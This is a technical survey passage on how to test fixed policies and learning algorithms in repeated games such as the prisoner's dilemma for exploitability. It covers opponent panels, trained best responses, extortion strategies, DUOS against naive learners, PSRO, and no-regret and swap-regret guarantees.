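Researchers commonly test a policy by playing it against a small panel: always cooperate, always defect, an opponent that moves at random, and a copy of the policy. They often add rival algorithms. Aghajohari and colleagues tested LOQA in the Coin Game against the two constant policies, copies, POLA and M-FOS. They say it avoids exploitation by a defector because it averaged −0.05 per step against always defect. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) follow the same protocol for a later shaping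 method, playing the trained policy against a league without further learning. Their claim that it is not exploited in the Coin Game also refers to always defect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the panel gives these expected scores over 20 rounds, with the policy's score first and the opponent's second:

| Policy | Always cooperate | Always defect | Random | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.95, 1.20 | 2.21, 2.34 | 3.00, 3.00 |
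| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.63, 2.47 | 1.98, 2.89 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3.00, 3.00 | 0.90, 1.40 | 1.84, 3.21 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| Always cooperate | 3.00, 3.00 | 0, 5.00 | 1.50, 4.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| Always defect | 5.00, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Tit-for-two-tats scores the same as tit-for-tat against a cooperator and against a copy of itself, and only 0.05 less against a defector. The only sign that it can be exploited is the random opponent's score of 3.21, which is higher than the score for mutual cooperation. A table of only the policy's own scores would not show this.

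Papers usually cite the always-defect column as evidence of resistance, but it proves little. A policy that remembers one round has five probabilities, and a match against a constant defector uses only three of them: the one for the opening move and the two for rounds after the opponent has defected. The other two do not affect the score.

A policy could play tit-for-tat until its partner defects and then cooperates, and cooperate unconditionally after that. Against always defect, always cooperate and a copy of itself, it would score exactly what tit-for-tat scores. But an opponent that defects, cooperates once and then defects for the remaining 18 rounds would average 4.75 per round and leave the policy with 0.25. This is exploitation by all three definitions, including security loss, which the always-defect test is supposed to detect.

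Testing against a larger panel of opponents helps expose weaknesses. There are only 32 deterministic opponents with a memory of one round, since each makes one of two choices in each of five situations. One of them is the alternating opponent that beats tit-for-two-tats, so playing all 32 would have exposed that weakness. Lee and colleagues used a wider set of fixed strategies when they trained DUOS, including tit-for-tat, the forgiving version above, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. But a game like the Coin Game has too many possible policies to list.

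### Training a best response

A stronger test is to search for the opponent that earns the most against the fixed policy, which is called a best response:

σ* = the σ that maximises W(π, σ).

Because the policy no longer changes, it is part of the opponent's environment, and finding σ* is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. In the matrix game, working backwards from the last round solves this problem exactly. In round 20 the opponent should defect, since no retaliation can follow. In round 19 it should choose the move with the highest total payoff over the last two rounds, and so on back to round 1. Each round needs a separate calculation for each situation the policy distinguishes.

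The last column below subtracts what tit-for-tat would earn against the same policy. Lee and colleagues score their learning rules similarly, by how much more a trained exploiter earns than a reference strategy.

| Policy | Best response earns | Policy earns | Gain over tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3.10 | 2.85 | 0.10 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 3.10 | 2.10 to 2.85 | 0.10 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 4.10 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
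| Always cooperate | 5.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The gain of 0.10 against both versions of tit-for-tat comes entirely from defecting in the last round, which any opponent can do to a policy that is still cooperating then. Hiding the match length would remove most of this effect. The gain against tit-for-two-tats comes from the whole match.

This reverses the ranking from the always-defect test, in which tit-for-two-tats (0.90) looked safer than forgiving tit-for-tat (0.63). Before the last round, an opponent cannot profit by defecting against forgiving tit-for-tat. Defecting gains the opponent 2 points immediately but lowers its expected payoff from cooperating in the next round from 3 points to 1, which cancels the gain. This holds only if the policy forgives at most a third of defections.

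At that rate, an opponent that defects in the last round earns the same whether it cooperates or alternates before then, but the policy earns 2.85 if the opponent cooperates and 2.10 if it alternates. A best-response test should therefore report both players' payoffs and, if several responses tie, the policy's lowest payoff among them.

A best response also differs from the most harmful opponent. Against tit-for-tat, the most profitable response is to cooperate until the last round, while the most harmful is to defect throughout, which lowers the opponent's own payoff by 1.90 points per round. The two are the same in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In a social dilemma, measuring security loss requires a second search, for the opponent that minimises U.

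For larger games, researchers have to train the exploiter. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in the Coin Game by fixing one player's policy and training a new selfish learner against it. The learner learned to exploit the purely cooperative policy but to cooperate with their approximate tit-for-tat, and in the latter case both players earned more than when the fixed player always defected. This is better evidence than a score against a ready-made defector, because the learner was free to look for any way of cheating.

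It is still weak evidence that no exploiter exists. Any opponent that training finds gives only a lower bound on the best response:

W(π, found opponent) ≤ W(π, σ*).

If an opponent trained against the policy does well, the policy is exploitable, but if it does badly, the policy may be sound or the training may have failed. Lerer and Peysakhovich saw signs of failed training. Learning against the always-defect policy was much slower, because a trained defector takes coins so quickly that a beginner rarely gets any to learn from. They also tried the experiment in a version of the video game Pong, where a player who scores gains one point and the other loses two, but the learning algorithm was unstable at the settings they needed.

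Some weaknesses are also hard to find by trial and error. Suppose a policy plays tit-for-tat but cooperates forever after its opponent makes one particular sequence of ten opening moves. An exploiter that explores at random will play that sequence in about one match in 1,024, and until then it will face only tit-for-tat. A deliberate back door is an extreme case, but a neural network can also respond oddly to situations that were rare in its training.

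A failed search is stronger evidence of resistance if the same exploiter, with the same budget, succeeds against policies with known weaknesses. The cooperative policy in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment was an easy control of this kind, since almost any selfish behaviour exploits it. A policy like tit-for-two-tats would be a harder one. A report of the search should also include the number of training runs, the amount of experience in each, and what the exploiter could observe and remember.

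A proof can sometimes replace the search for exploits, but only if the trained agent meets the proof's assumptions. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if approximate tit-for-tat knew the exact value of every move, even an omniscient partner would do best by cooperating whenever the agent was cooperating. The proof also assumes that retaliation can always make the partner lose more than it gained by defecting. The agent they trained only estimates the values of moves, and it ignores gains below a threshold. The threshold prevents mistaken retaliation but lets a partner make small gains unpunished, so the trained agent still needs testing.

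### Powers and Shoham's criteria

Each of these tests checks for one weakness. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, combined three requirements, all stated in terms of payoffs. They argued that an agent should be judged by how much it earns, and objected that some earlier criteria constrained how it played, for example by requiring it to settle on a fixed strategy.

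They also objected to a standard based on regret, which leaves out the effect of an agent's moves on its opponent's later moves. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same opposing moves. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for 20 rounds earns 3 per round. Constant defection would have earned 5 per round against the same cooperative moves, so the agent has a regret of 2 per round. But if it had really defected throughout, tit-for-tat would have retaliated and the agent would have earned 1.2 per round.

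Powers and Shoham's own criteria are:

- **Targeted optimality:** against every opponent in a chosen class, the agent earns at least V_BR − ε, where V_BR is what a best response to that opponent would earn.
- **Compatibility:** in self-play, the agent earns at least V_self − ε. To find V_self, take the Nash equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting another, and use the player's lowest payoff among them.
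- **Safety:** against any opponent whatever, the agent earns at least v − ε, where v is the security value.

The agent has to meet all three with probability at least 1 − δ in every match longer than some number of rounds T₀, which may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes and the spread of the payoffs. The criteria therefore limit how long learning can take, but only loosely. For Powers and Shoham's own algorithm, T₀ is proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the spread of the payoffs. With b = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 2.5 million rounds before any constant factor, so the guarantee does not cover a match of 20 rounds.

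Powers and Shoham wrote their criteria for learning algorithms, but the criteria can also be used to test a fixed policy. The safety condition distinguishes losses that stop from losses that continue. Tit-for-tat never falls more than 1 point in total below its security value against any opponent, so its average shortfall over T rounds is at most 1/T. Forgiving tit-for-tat loses a third of a point per round to a defector throughout the match, so it fails for any ε below one third.

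Tit-for-two-tats passes because it never falls more than 2 points in total below the security value against any opponent. But an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns an average of 4 points per round against it.

The result also depends heavily on the class of opponents chosen for targeted optimality. Powers and Shoham proved their algorithm correct for stationary opponents, which draw their moves from the same distribution in every round, regardless of earlier moves. With this class, a policy that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma can satisfy all three criteria. Defecting is the best response to any stationary opponent, and it meets the safety condition. It also meets compatibility if the equilibria are those of a single round, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

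Adding tit-for-tat to the target class changes this, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, which earns about 3, while always defecting earns little more than 1. Powers and colleagues give this example in their 2006 paper and extend the approach to opponents that adapt to a limited number of past rounds. For a social dilemma, the target class should include some opponents that reward cooperation.

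### Lerer and Peysakhovich's measures

Lerer and Peysakhovich use three scores that need only a handful of matches. Let S(X, Y) be the average score of policy X when it plays Y, and let C and D be the cooperative and defecting policies:

- Self-match = S(X, X)
- Safety = S(X, D) − S(D, D)
- Incentive to cooperate = S(C, X) − S(D, X)

The last is the difference between what a partner earns from X by always cooperating and by always defecting. It is positive if cooperation pays better. "Safety" here has a narrower meaning than in Powers and Shoham's criteria, because it involves one opponent instead of all of them. In the 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the scores are:

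| Policy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | −0.05 | 1.80 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3.00 | −0.10 | 1.60 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 3.00 | −0.37 | 0.53 |
| Always cooperate | 3.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

The incentive score is useful because it separates policies that reward cooperation from those that merely survive defection. In the Coin Game it was −41 for the cooperative policy, −58 for the defecting policy and 33 for approximate tit-for-tat. But because it compares only two extreme partners, it again underrates forgiving tit-for-tat. It also rates tit-for-two-tats nearly as high as tit-for-tat, since neither partner alternates between cooperation and defection.

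Self-match can reveal a different fault. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a policy that cooperates until its partner departs from the expected cooperative action and then defects for good. It had a perfect safety score of 0. In theory, two such agents cooperate forever, but in the Coin Game they scored 2 with each other, the same as two defectors, because the policy treated harmless differences in movement as defection.

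### Extortion

An opponent can also exploit a policy while leaving it better off than if both defected. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player with a memory of one round can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores. If X is the extortioner and Y its partner, X can enforce

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1),

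where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is at least 1. With χ = 3, every point that Y gains above 1 gives X three.

The construction uses the fact that, over a long match, the share of rounds in which X cooperates is the same whether one counts from the first round or the second. X's probability of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if X has just cooperated, therefore averages zero over the match. X can choose its probability of cooperating after each outcome so that this difference is always the same small multiple of (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1). That expression must then also average zero, which is the relation X wants to enforce.

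With a multiple of 1/26, the calculation is:

| Last round | X's payoff − 1 | Y's payoff − 1 | Combination | Divided by 26 | X's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Y best-responds to this fixed X, choosing the policy that earns Y the most. If Y always defects, the match settles into mutual defection and both earn 1. Y's best policy is to cooperate in every round, although X then cooperates in only 7 rounds out of 11. Y earns 1.91 and X earns 3.73. Y earns more than its security value, so it has no security loss, but X still exploits it profitably.

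A partner that improves gradually also seems to end up giving the extortioner its maximum score. Press and Dyson simulated a partner, Y, that made small changes to its policy, each raising its own score, against an extortioner, X, with χ = 5. All ten runs they show, and many more, ended with X at its maximum of 3.94 and Y at 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens. Raising χ further brings X's maximum score towards 4.33 but brings Y's towards 1, where Y no longer has a reason to cooperate.

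A partner can refuse extortion by giving up some of its own payoff. Tit-for-tat keeps the two long-run scores equal, and the relation allows equal scores only when both are 1. Two extortioners also hold each other to 1. This fits the finding in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* that extortionate strategies do not take over evolving populations. At χ = 1 the relation becomes s_X = s_Y, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

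Extortioners are useful in a panel because they show whether a policy gives in to an unfair offer. The policy under test may also be an extortioner. It would then pass every test for exploitation in a long match, because it cannot score below 1 or below its opponent, and an opponent that best-responds to it earns only 1.91. Its score of 1 against a copy of itself would reveal that it is an extortioner, as would comparing both players' payoffs in the best-response test.

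Training can produce exploitative policies without anyone designing them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents trained to shape naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma learned policies close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, whereas random policies did not resemble those strategies.

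## Testing a learning process for exploitation

The tests for a fixed policy do not directly apply to an agent that is still learning, because an opponent can influence which policy the agent adopts next. Even if every update is a good reply to what the opponent just did, the agent can still lose over its lifetime if the opponent changes its behaviour after each update.

A very simple learner shows how this works. Before each 20-round match of the prisoner's dilemma, it chooses between always cooperate and always defect, taking whichever would have earned more against its opponent's previous policy. The opponent alternates between tit-for-tat and always defect. After a match against tit-for-tat, the learner switches to cooperation, which would have earned 3 per round instead of 1.2, and then meets a defector. After that match it switches back to defection, and then meets tit-for-tat again:

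| Opponent's policy | Learner's policy | Learner earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Always defect | Always cooperate | 0 | 5.00 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 2.98 |

The learner averages 0.60 per round, which is below its security value of 1. If it had defected in every round without learning, it would have averaged 1.10.

Over the learner's lifetime, an opponent cannot earn more than the average of what a best response would earn against each policy the learner held. In the example that limit is 3.00, and the opponent comes close to it. A learner that could hold only sound policies would therefore be safe. But testing its starting policy, or the policy it reaches with a friendly partner, does not show that all its possible policies are sound, because a different opponent would lead it to different ones.

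### The value of a lifetime

Suppose that in match k the agent plays policy π_k and its opponent plays σ_k. With U for the agent's payoff per round and W for the opponent's, the lifetime values are

agent: w₀U(π₀, σ₀) + w₁U(π₁, σ₁) + … + w_N U(π_N, σ_N)

opponent: w₀W(π₀, σ₀) + w₁W(π₁, σ₁) + … + w_N W(π_N, σ_N)

where the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the plain average over the lifetime. To train and test DUOS, the shaper that learns a rule for updating its policy, Lee and colleagues used weights that favour early matches.

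An exploiter of a learning process is an opponent trained to maximise its own lifetime value. Unlike a best response to a fixed policy, it may accept a lower payoff now to change what the agent does later. The alternating opponent does this on a small scale. Against the defecting learner, it could earn 1.00 by defecting, but it instead earns 0.95 by playing tit-for-tat, then earns 5 in the next match.

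### DUOS against a naive learner

The clearest measured case of exploitation is in Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, where a shaper called DUOS exploited a naive learner. By the end, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. The learner averaged 0.90 points per round over its lifetime, which is below its security value of 1. The standard error over five training runs of DUOS is 0.03, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.98 and excludes the security value. The learner's payoff was also still falling, since the cooperation rates and DUOS's payoff in the last match imply that the learner earned only about 0.57 points per round there.

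The naive learner received DUOS's exact policy after every match and followed the exact gradient of its own payoff, while DUOS received only the moves from the last match. Poor information on the naive learner's side therefore does not explain the result. The learner also took larger steps than any naive learner in DUOS's training.

DUOS might have ended up with a policy that makes cooperation attractive to any naive learner, in which case the changes along the way would not matter. Lee and colleagues ruled this out by replaying each lifetime, from the same initial policy for the learner, against DUOS's final policy:

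| | DUOS keeps updating | DUOS's final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's payoff, lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's payoff, lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

Each difference had the same sign in all five runs. Because the changing policy caused the cooperation, a test of only DUOS's final policy would have missed nearly all of its ability to exploit this opponent.

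The control does not show whether DUOS has to react to the individual learner. A fixed sequence of policies might work equally well, as the alternating opponent's sequence does in the simple example. Replaying the sequence recorded in one lifetime against a naive learner with a different starting policy would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Training an exploiter against a learning rule

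DUOS can itself be the target of such an opponent. The test that Lee and colleagues used to find out how much others can gain from it has four steps:

1. Freeze the rule that turns experience into updates. The agent still begins each lifetime with a random policy and still changes it after every match.
2. Train a new exploiter against the rule. Theirs is a small neural network. Before each match, it receives the agent's current policy, its own previous policy and the fraction of the lifetime that has passed, and it outputs a policy for the match. Training adjusts the network to raise its lifetime value.
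3. Measure the exploiter's lifetime value on new lifetimes. They used 1,024 lifetimes of 100 matches.
4. Put a reference strategy in the exploiter's place, measure its lifetime value against the same rule, and subtract.

The result is the exploitability score:

exploitability = exploiter's lifetime value − reference strategy's lifetime value.

In matching pennies, the reference chooses heads or tails at random, so its average payoff is 0 against any opponent. The score is therefore the exploiter's average payoff. The exploiter gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so a score of 0.2 means it wins 60% of the time.

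The reference in the prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat. An agent that always cooperates would score 2, because a defector earns 5 from it and tit-for-tat earns 3. An agent that always defects would score 0.04, because tit-for-tat loses the first round to it. (These scores treat each match as indefinitely long, with later rounds counting less, so the exploiter gains nothing by defecting in a known last round.)

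The exploiter sees the agent's policy before each match, which an ordinary opponent would not. This makes the test stricter, but an opponent can also exploit an agent with less information. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) considers an optimiser that knows only the family of learning rules its opponent's rule belongs to. Each rule responds to counts of the last m moves. The optimiser treats choosing a plan as a bandit problem, trying out options to learn their average rewards. Over T rounds against one of F possible rules, it earns at least half of the best achievable total, minus a loss that grows as √(FmT) + m. With 10 rules, a memory of 100 moves and a million rounds, the loss is about 0.03 per round, leaving out constants.

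However, the exploiter does not observe the internal memory of DUOS's rule, and a larger network or longer training might find a better attack. As with fixed policies, a trained exploiter's earnings are only a lower bound on what the best exploiter could earn.

### Training against a pool of exploiters

The exploiters can also serve as training partners. Lee and colleagues adapted policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which alternates between finding an opponent that beats the current agent and training the agent against all the opponents found so far. Their version repeats this cycle six times.

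Each cycle starts by training a fresh exploiter against the latest rule. The program then records the lifetime value that each earlier version of the rule earns against each exploiter in the pool. It uses these values to compute the mixture of exploiters that minimizes the highest value any earlier version can earn against it. Finally, it trains the rule further, with 30% of the weight on exploiters from that mixture, 30% on self-play, 25% on naive learners and 15% on fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

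The pool keeps its old exploiters because an agent that always faced only the newest one could go back and forth between rules. Suppose rule A earns 1 against exploiter X and 3 against exploiter Y, while rule B earns 3 against X and 1 against Y. Training only against X favours B, and training only against Y favours A. Against an equal mixture of X and Y, both rules earn an average of 2, and only a rule that copes with both exploiters can do better.

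The results differed between the two games:

| Game | Before PSRO | After PSRO | Change, with 95% interval | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.232 (−0.292 to −0.171) | 10 of 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.029 (−0.114 to +0.057) | 3 of 5 |

In matching pennies, a fresh exploiter's share of wins fell from about 69% to 57%. DUOS also did better against shapers outside its training pool. Its average margin per round rose from −0.02 to +0.12 against M-FOS and from −0.09 to +0.02 against SHAPER. This suggests that it learned more than how to beat the exploiters in the pool.

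In the prisoner's dilemma, the interval includes zero, so the experiment does not show that PSRO helped. There was less room for improvement because the starting score was already low (always cooperating scores 2). The method also fits this game less well because it picks the mixture of exploiters that lowers DUOS's payoff most, while the score measures what an exploiter gains. These are equivalent in matching pennies, where one player's loss is the other's gain, but they can differ in the prisoner's dilemma.

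Even in matching pennies, the exploiters may not account for all of the improvement. The rule trained for 800 steps before PSRO and 1,200 more during it, and the later steps also added fixed strategies and a wider range of naive learners. A control with 1,200 extra steps and no exploiters would show how much the exploiters contributed.

### Gains to the exploiter and losses to the victim

The exploitability score does not include the learner's own earnings. The alternating opponent from the start of this section holds the learner to 0.60 per round but earns 2.98, slightly less than the 3 that tit-for-tat would earn once the learner had begun to cooperate, so its score would be −0.02. The test would still flag this learner, because an extortioner could keep it cooperating and earn about 3.73. But the learner would earn about 1.91 against the extortioner, so the reported attack would be much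 less harmful than the one with the negative score.

The naive learner's results against four shapers in Lee and colleagues' tournament also show the two quantities separating:

| Shaper | Shaper earns | Naive learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |

Compared with mutual cooperation, all four earn more and leave the learner with less. Only DUOS pushes the learner below its security value, although the gains of DUOS and M-FOS differ by just 0.08. In Chicken, a rule can score much worse on exploitability while earning more. A fuller test would report the learner's lifetime value beside the exploiter's and train another opponent solely to lower the learner's value.

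### What a no-regret guarantee promises

Some learning algorithms come with a proof that covers every possible opponent, which no trained exploiter can provide. The most common guarantee concerns regret, the learner's shortfall from the best single action against the same opposing moves. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, n, grows, whatever the opponent does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights, which makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its total past payoff. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected regret per round is at most

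2h√(ln k / n).

In a two-player game, whatever mix of moves the opponent plays, at least one fixed action would have earned the security value or more against it. A no-regret learner therefore cannot stay below its security value indefinitely.

This protection limits cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Whichever move the other player makes, cooperating earns 1 or 2 points less than defecting, so a learner's regret is at least the share of rounds in which it cooperated. By the bound above, exponential weights cooperates in at most 26% of the first 1,000 rounds and 2.6% of the first 100,000. This holds even against tit-for-tat, where it ends up earning about 1 point per round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

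The guarantee is compatible with cooperation if an "action" is a whole policy and a "round" is a whole match. Regret then depends on what each policy would have earned against the opponent's policy, including the effects of any retaliation. But it takes longer to learn which of the 32 deterministic policies with a memory of one round is best. After 50 matches, the bound on regret is 2.6 points per round, which is too loose to be useful. It takes about 35,000 matches to bring the bound down to 0.1.

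The naive learner that faced DUOS had regret of at least 0.10 per round over its 50 matches, because it would have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting against the same policies. A no-regret learner could also have done this badly over 50 matches, but not over an unlimited number.

### Profiting from a no-regret learner

A no-regret learner can avoid a security loss and still be steered to an opponent's advantage. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how much a strategic player, the optimiser, can gain by playing against such a learner. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the payoff the optimiser would get if it committed to the best possible mixture of actions and the learner played its best reply.

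Under a mild condition on the game, the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value simply by repeating almost the same mixture until the learner adapts. It cannot earn more in the long run if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has only two actions. With three actions it sometimes can. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, where the optimiser chooses the row and its payoff comes first. The small bonus of 0.1 stands in for a quantity that depends on the algorithm:

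| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff against Right is at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

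Now suppose that the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far, and that the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500:

| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner's choice up to then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right |

From round 551, Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but its total still includes the losses from the first half. The learner plays Right for 450 rounds, and the optimiser earns 900 points, an average of 0.9 per round over all 1,000 rounds. The learner finishes with a total of 0, the same as the best fixed action, so it has no regret.

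Algorithms such as exponential weights move between actions gradually, but they too rely on total past payoffs, and the proof covers them. As Hartline recounts, Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can exploit this weakness in repeated sales to take a buyer's entire surplus.

The learner in this example also earns its security value of 0, so the optimiser gains 0.9 per round without pushing the learner below what it could guarantee itself. But the learner misses out on the 450 points it could have earned by playing Middle instead of Right from round 551 on.

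### Swap regret

Swap regret, a stricter form of regret, compares the learner's total with what it would have earned under the best rule for replacing its actions. In the example, the rule "play Middle wherever I played Right" gains those 450 points, so the swap regret is 0.45 per round, although the ordinary regret is 0.

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose swap regret shrinks to zero. The argument groups the rounds by the learner's action. If swap regret is close to zero, Right must be nearly a best reply to the optimiser's mixture of moves over the rounds in which the learner played Right. The optimiser's average payoff in those rounds is therefore nearly what it would earn by committing to that mixture openly, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same holds for every other action. In the example,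 a no-swap-regret learner would judge Right only on the rounds since it began playing Right, and would soon move to Middle.

This protection has several limits.

The best bound that Hartline gives for swap regret is 2h√(k ln k / n). With the 32 policies of the prisoner's dilemma, guaranteeing a swap regret of 0.1 takes about 1.1 million matches, 32 times as many as for ordinary regret. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) describes newer algorithms for which the number of matches needed grows much more slowly with the number of actions, but exponentially as the target regret gets smaller. Even a small remaining regret can let the optimiser gain a lot. Hartline gives a game in which the learner's two actions differ by at most ε, and an average swap regret of r lets the optimiser gain r/ε. With ε = 0.01, a regret of 0.005 lets the optimiser gain 0.5 per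 round.

An optimiser that cannot beat the Stackelberg value may still earn a lot. If actions are whole policies, the Stackelberg value of the prisoner's dilemma is at least what an extortioner earns by committing to its policy. In long matches, the extortioner's earnings approach 4.33 per round, while the learner gets barely more than 1. A no-swap-regret learner would eventually avoid the loss that DUOS inflicted on the naive learner, but the proof does not rule out the learner's opponent earning more than the 3.96 that DUOS did.

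In games with sequences of moves or private information, there are several ways to define swap regret, and the strongest may be infeasible to minimise. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called profile swap regret. The paper proves that keeping this regret low is necessary and sufficient to stop an opponent from beating the Stackelberg value, and gives efficient algorithms for doing so. However, computing profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. An evaluator would have to rely on the proof, since they could not easily check the guarantee from game logs.

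A group of learners may be open to manipulation even if each member has no swap regret. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) give the example of sellers whose pricing algorithms all face the owner of one marketplace. They constructed algorithms that protect the whole group, so that the owner gains nothing by varying its behaviour over time, but these algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved that no efficient algorithms can combine this protection with no regret in general games, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

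### Pareto-optimal learning algorithms

Resisting manipulation does not always benefit a learner, because in some settings both sides earn more if the learner can be steered. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) therefore compare algorithms by what they earn against all possible optimisers. The learner commits to an algorithm without knowing the optimiser's payoffs, and the optimiser then plays the sequence of actions that maximises its own payoff. One algorithm dominates another if it earns at least as much against every optimiser and clearly more against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

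The paper's main tool is the menu, the set of long-run average outcomes that an optimiser can bring about against a given algorithm. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and every no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. An optimiser can use the extra outcomes in a larger menu to manipulate the learner, though some of them may benefit the learner. The paper proves that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal, while multiplicative weights and a wider family of common algorithms are dominated in some games. Infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, so the criterion rules out some poor choices but doesn't identify a single best one.

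The prisoner's dilemma shows why no ranking of learners holds for every partner. If actions are single moves, a no-swap-regret learner's menu consists of outcomes in which it defects. An optimiser with the usual payoffs will then choose mutual defection, which earns the learner 1. A learner that cooperates for as long as its partner does, and defects otherwise, earns 3 against the same optimiser. But against a partner that prefers to cooperate whatever happens, the defecting learner earns 5 and the conditional cooperator 3. Neither learner dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on which partners the learner expects to meet.

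*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) represents this expectation as a list of possible opponents, each with a probability. If the learner must be no-regret, its best algorithm can be computed efficiently. That algorithm offers each type of opponent an agreed pattern of play and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from it. The no-regret requirement excludes lasting cooperation over single moves in the prisoner's dilemma, but without it the paper's general method is efficient only if the game or the list of opponents is small.

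### The evolution of learning rules

Biologists have asked the related question of whether natural selection would preserve a learning rule in a population where other rules can do better. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2022) compares two rules. Both make a small random change to a strategy and keep it if it improves the learner's objective. A selfish learner's objective is its own payoff. In fairness-mediated team learning, the objective is a higher joint payoff when the two players earn similar amounts, and a smaller gap between their payoffs when they do not.

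In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that McAvoy and colleagues simulated, a cooperator gives up 1 and its partner gains 2. Out of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners, about 6% reached mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When a fairness-mediated learner replaced one member of each pair, most pairs cooperated, even if both players began by always defecting. Two players who always defect get equal payoffs, so the fairness-mediated learner adjusts its strategy to raise the joint payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first, but once its cooperation depends on what its partner did, cooperating becomes the selfish partner's best reply. If the partner exploits the fairness-mediated learner, the gap between their payoffs grows, and the learner gives priority to closing it.

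A fairness-mediated learner in a selfish population therefore earns close to 1 per round, while most selfish pairs earn 0, which makes selfish learning unstable. This held when learning rules evolved slowly compared with strategies, but selection favoured selfish learning when both changed at a similar pace. Quick selection probably penalises fairness-mediated learners for their early losses, before cooperation brings a benefit. The experiments used selfish learners as partners, not trained exploiters, so they show that the rule can lead a selfish partner to cooperate but do not test how well it would withstand a deliberate attack.

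How strongly a learner responds to payoffs can also evolve. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) studied sensitivity, defined as how likely an individual is to switch to a strategy that looks better. In many of their scenarios, sensitivity rose without limit, as one would expect if more accurate learning were always an advantage. But in stag hunt and snowdrift games, it often settled at a finite value or the population split into groups with different sensitivities. Noisy learning can therefore persist even if better learning takes no extra effort.

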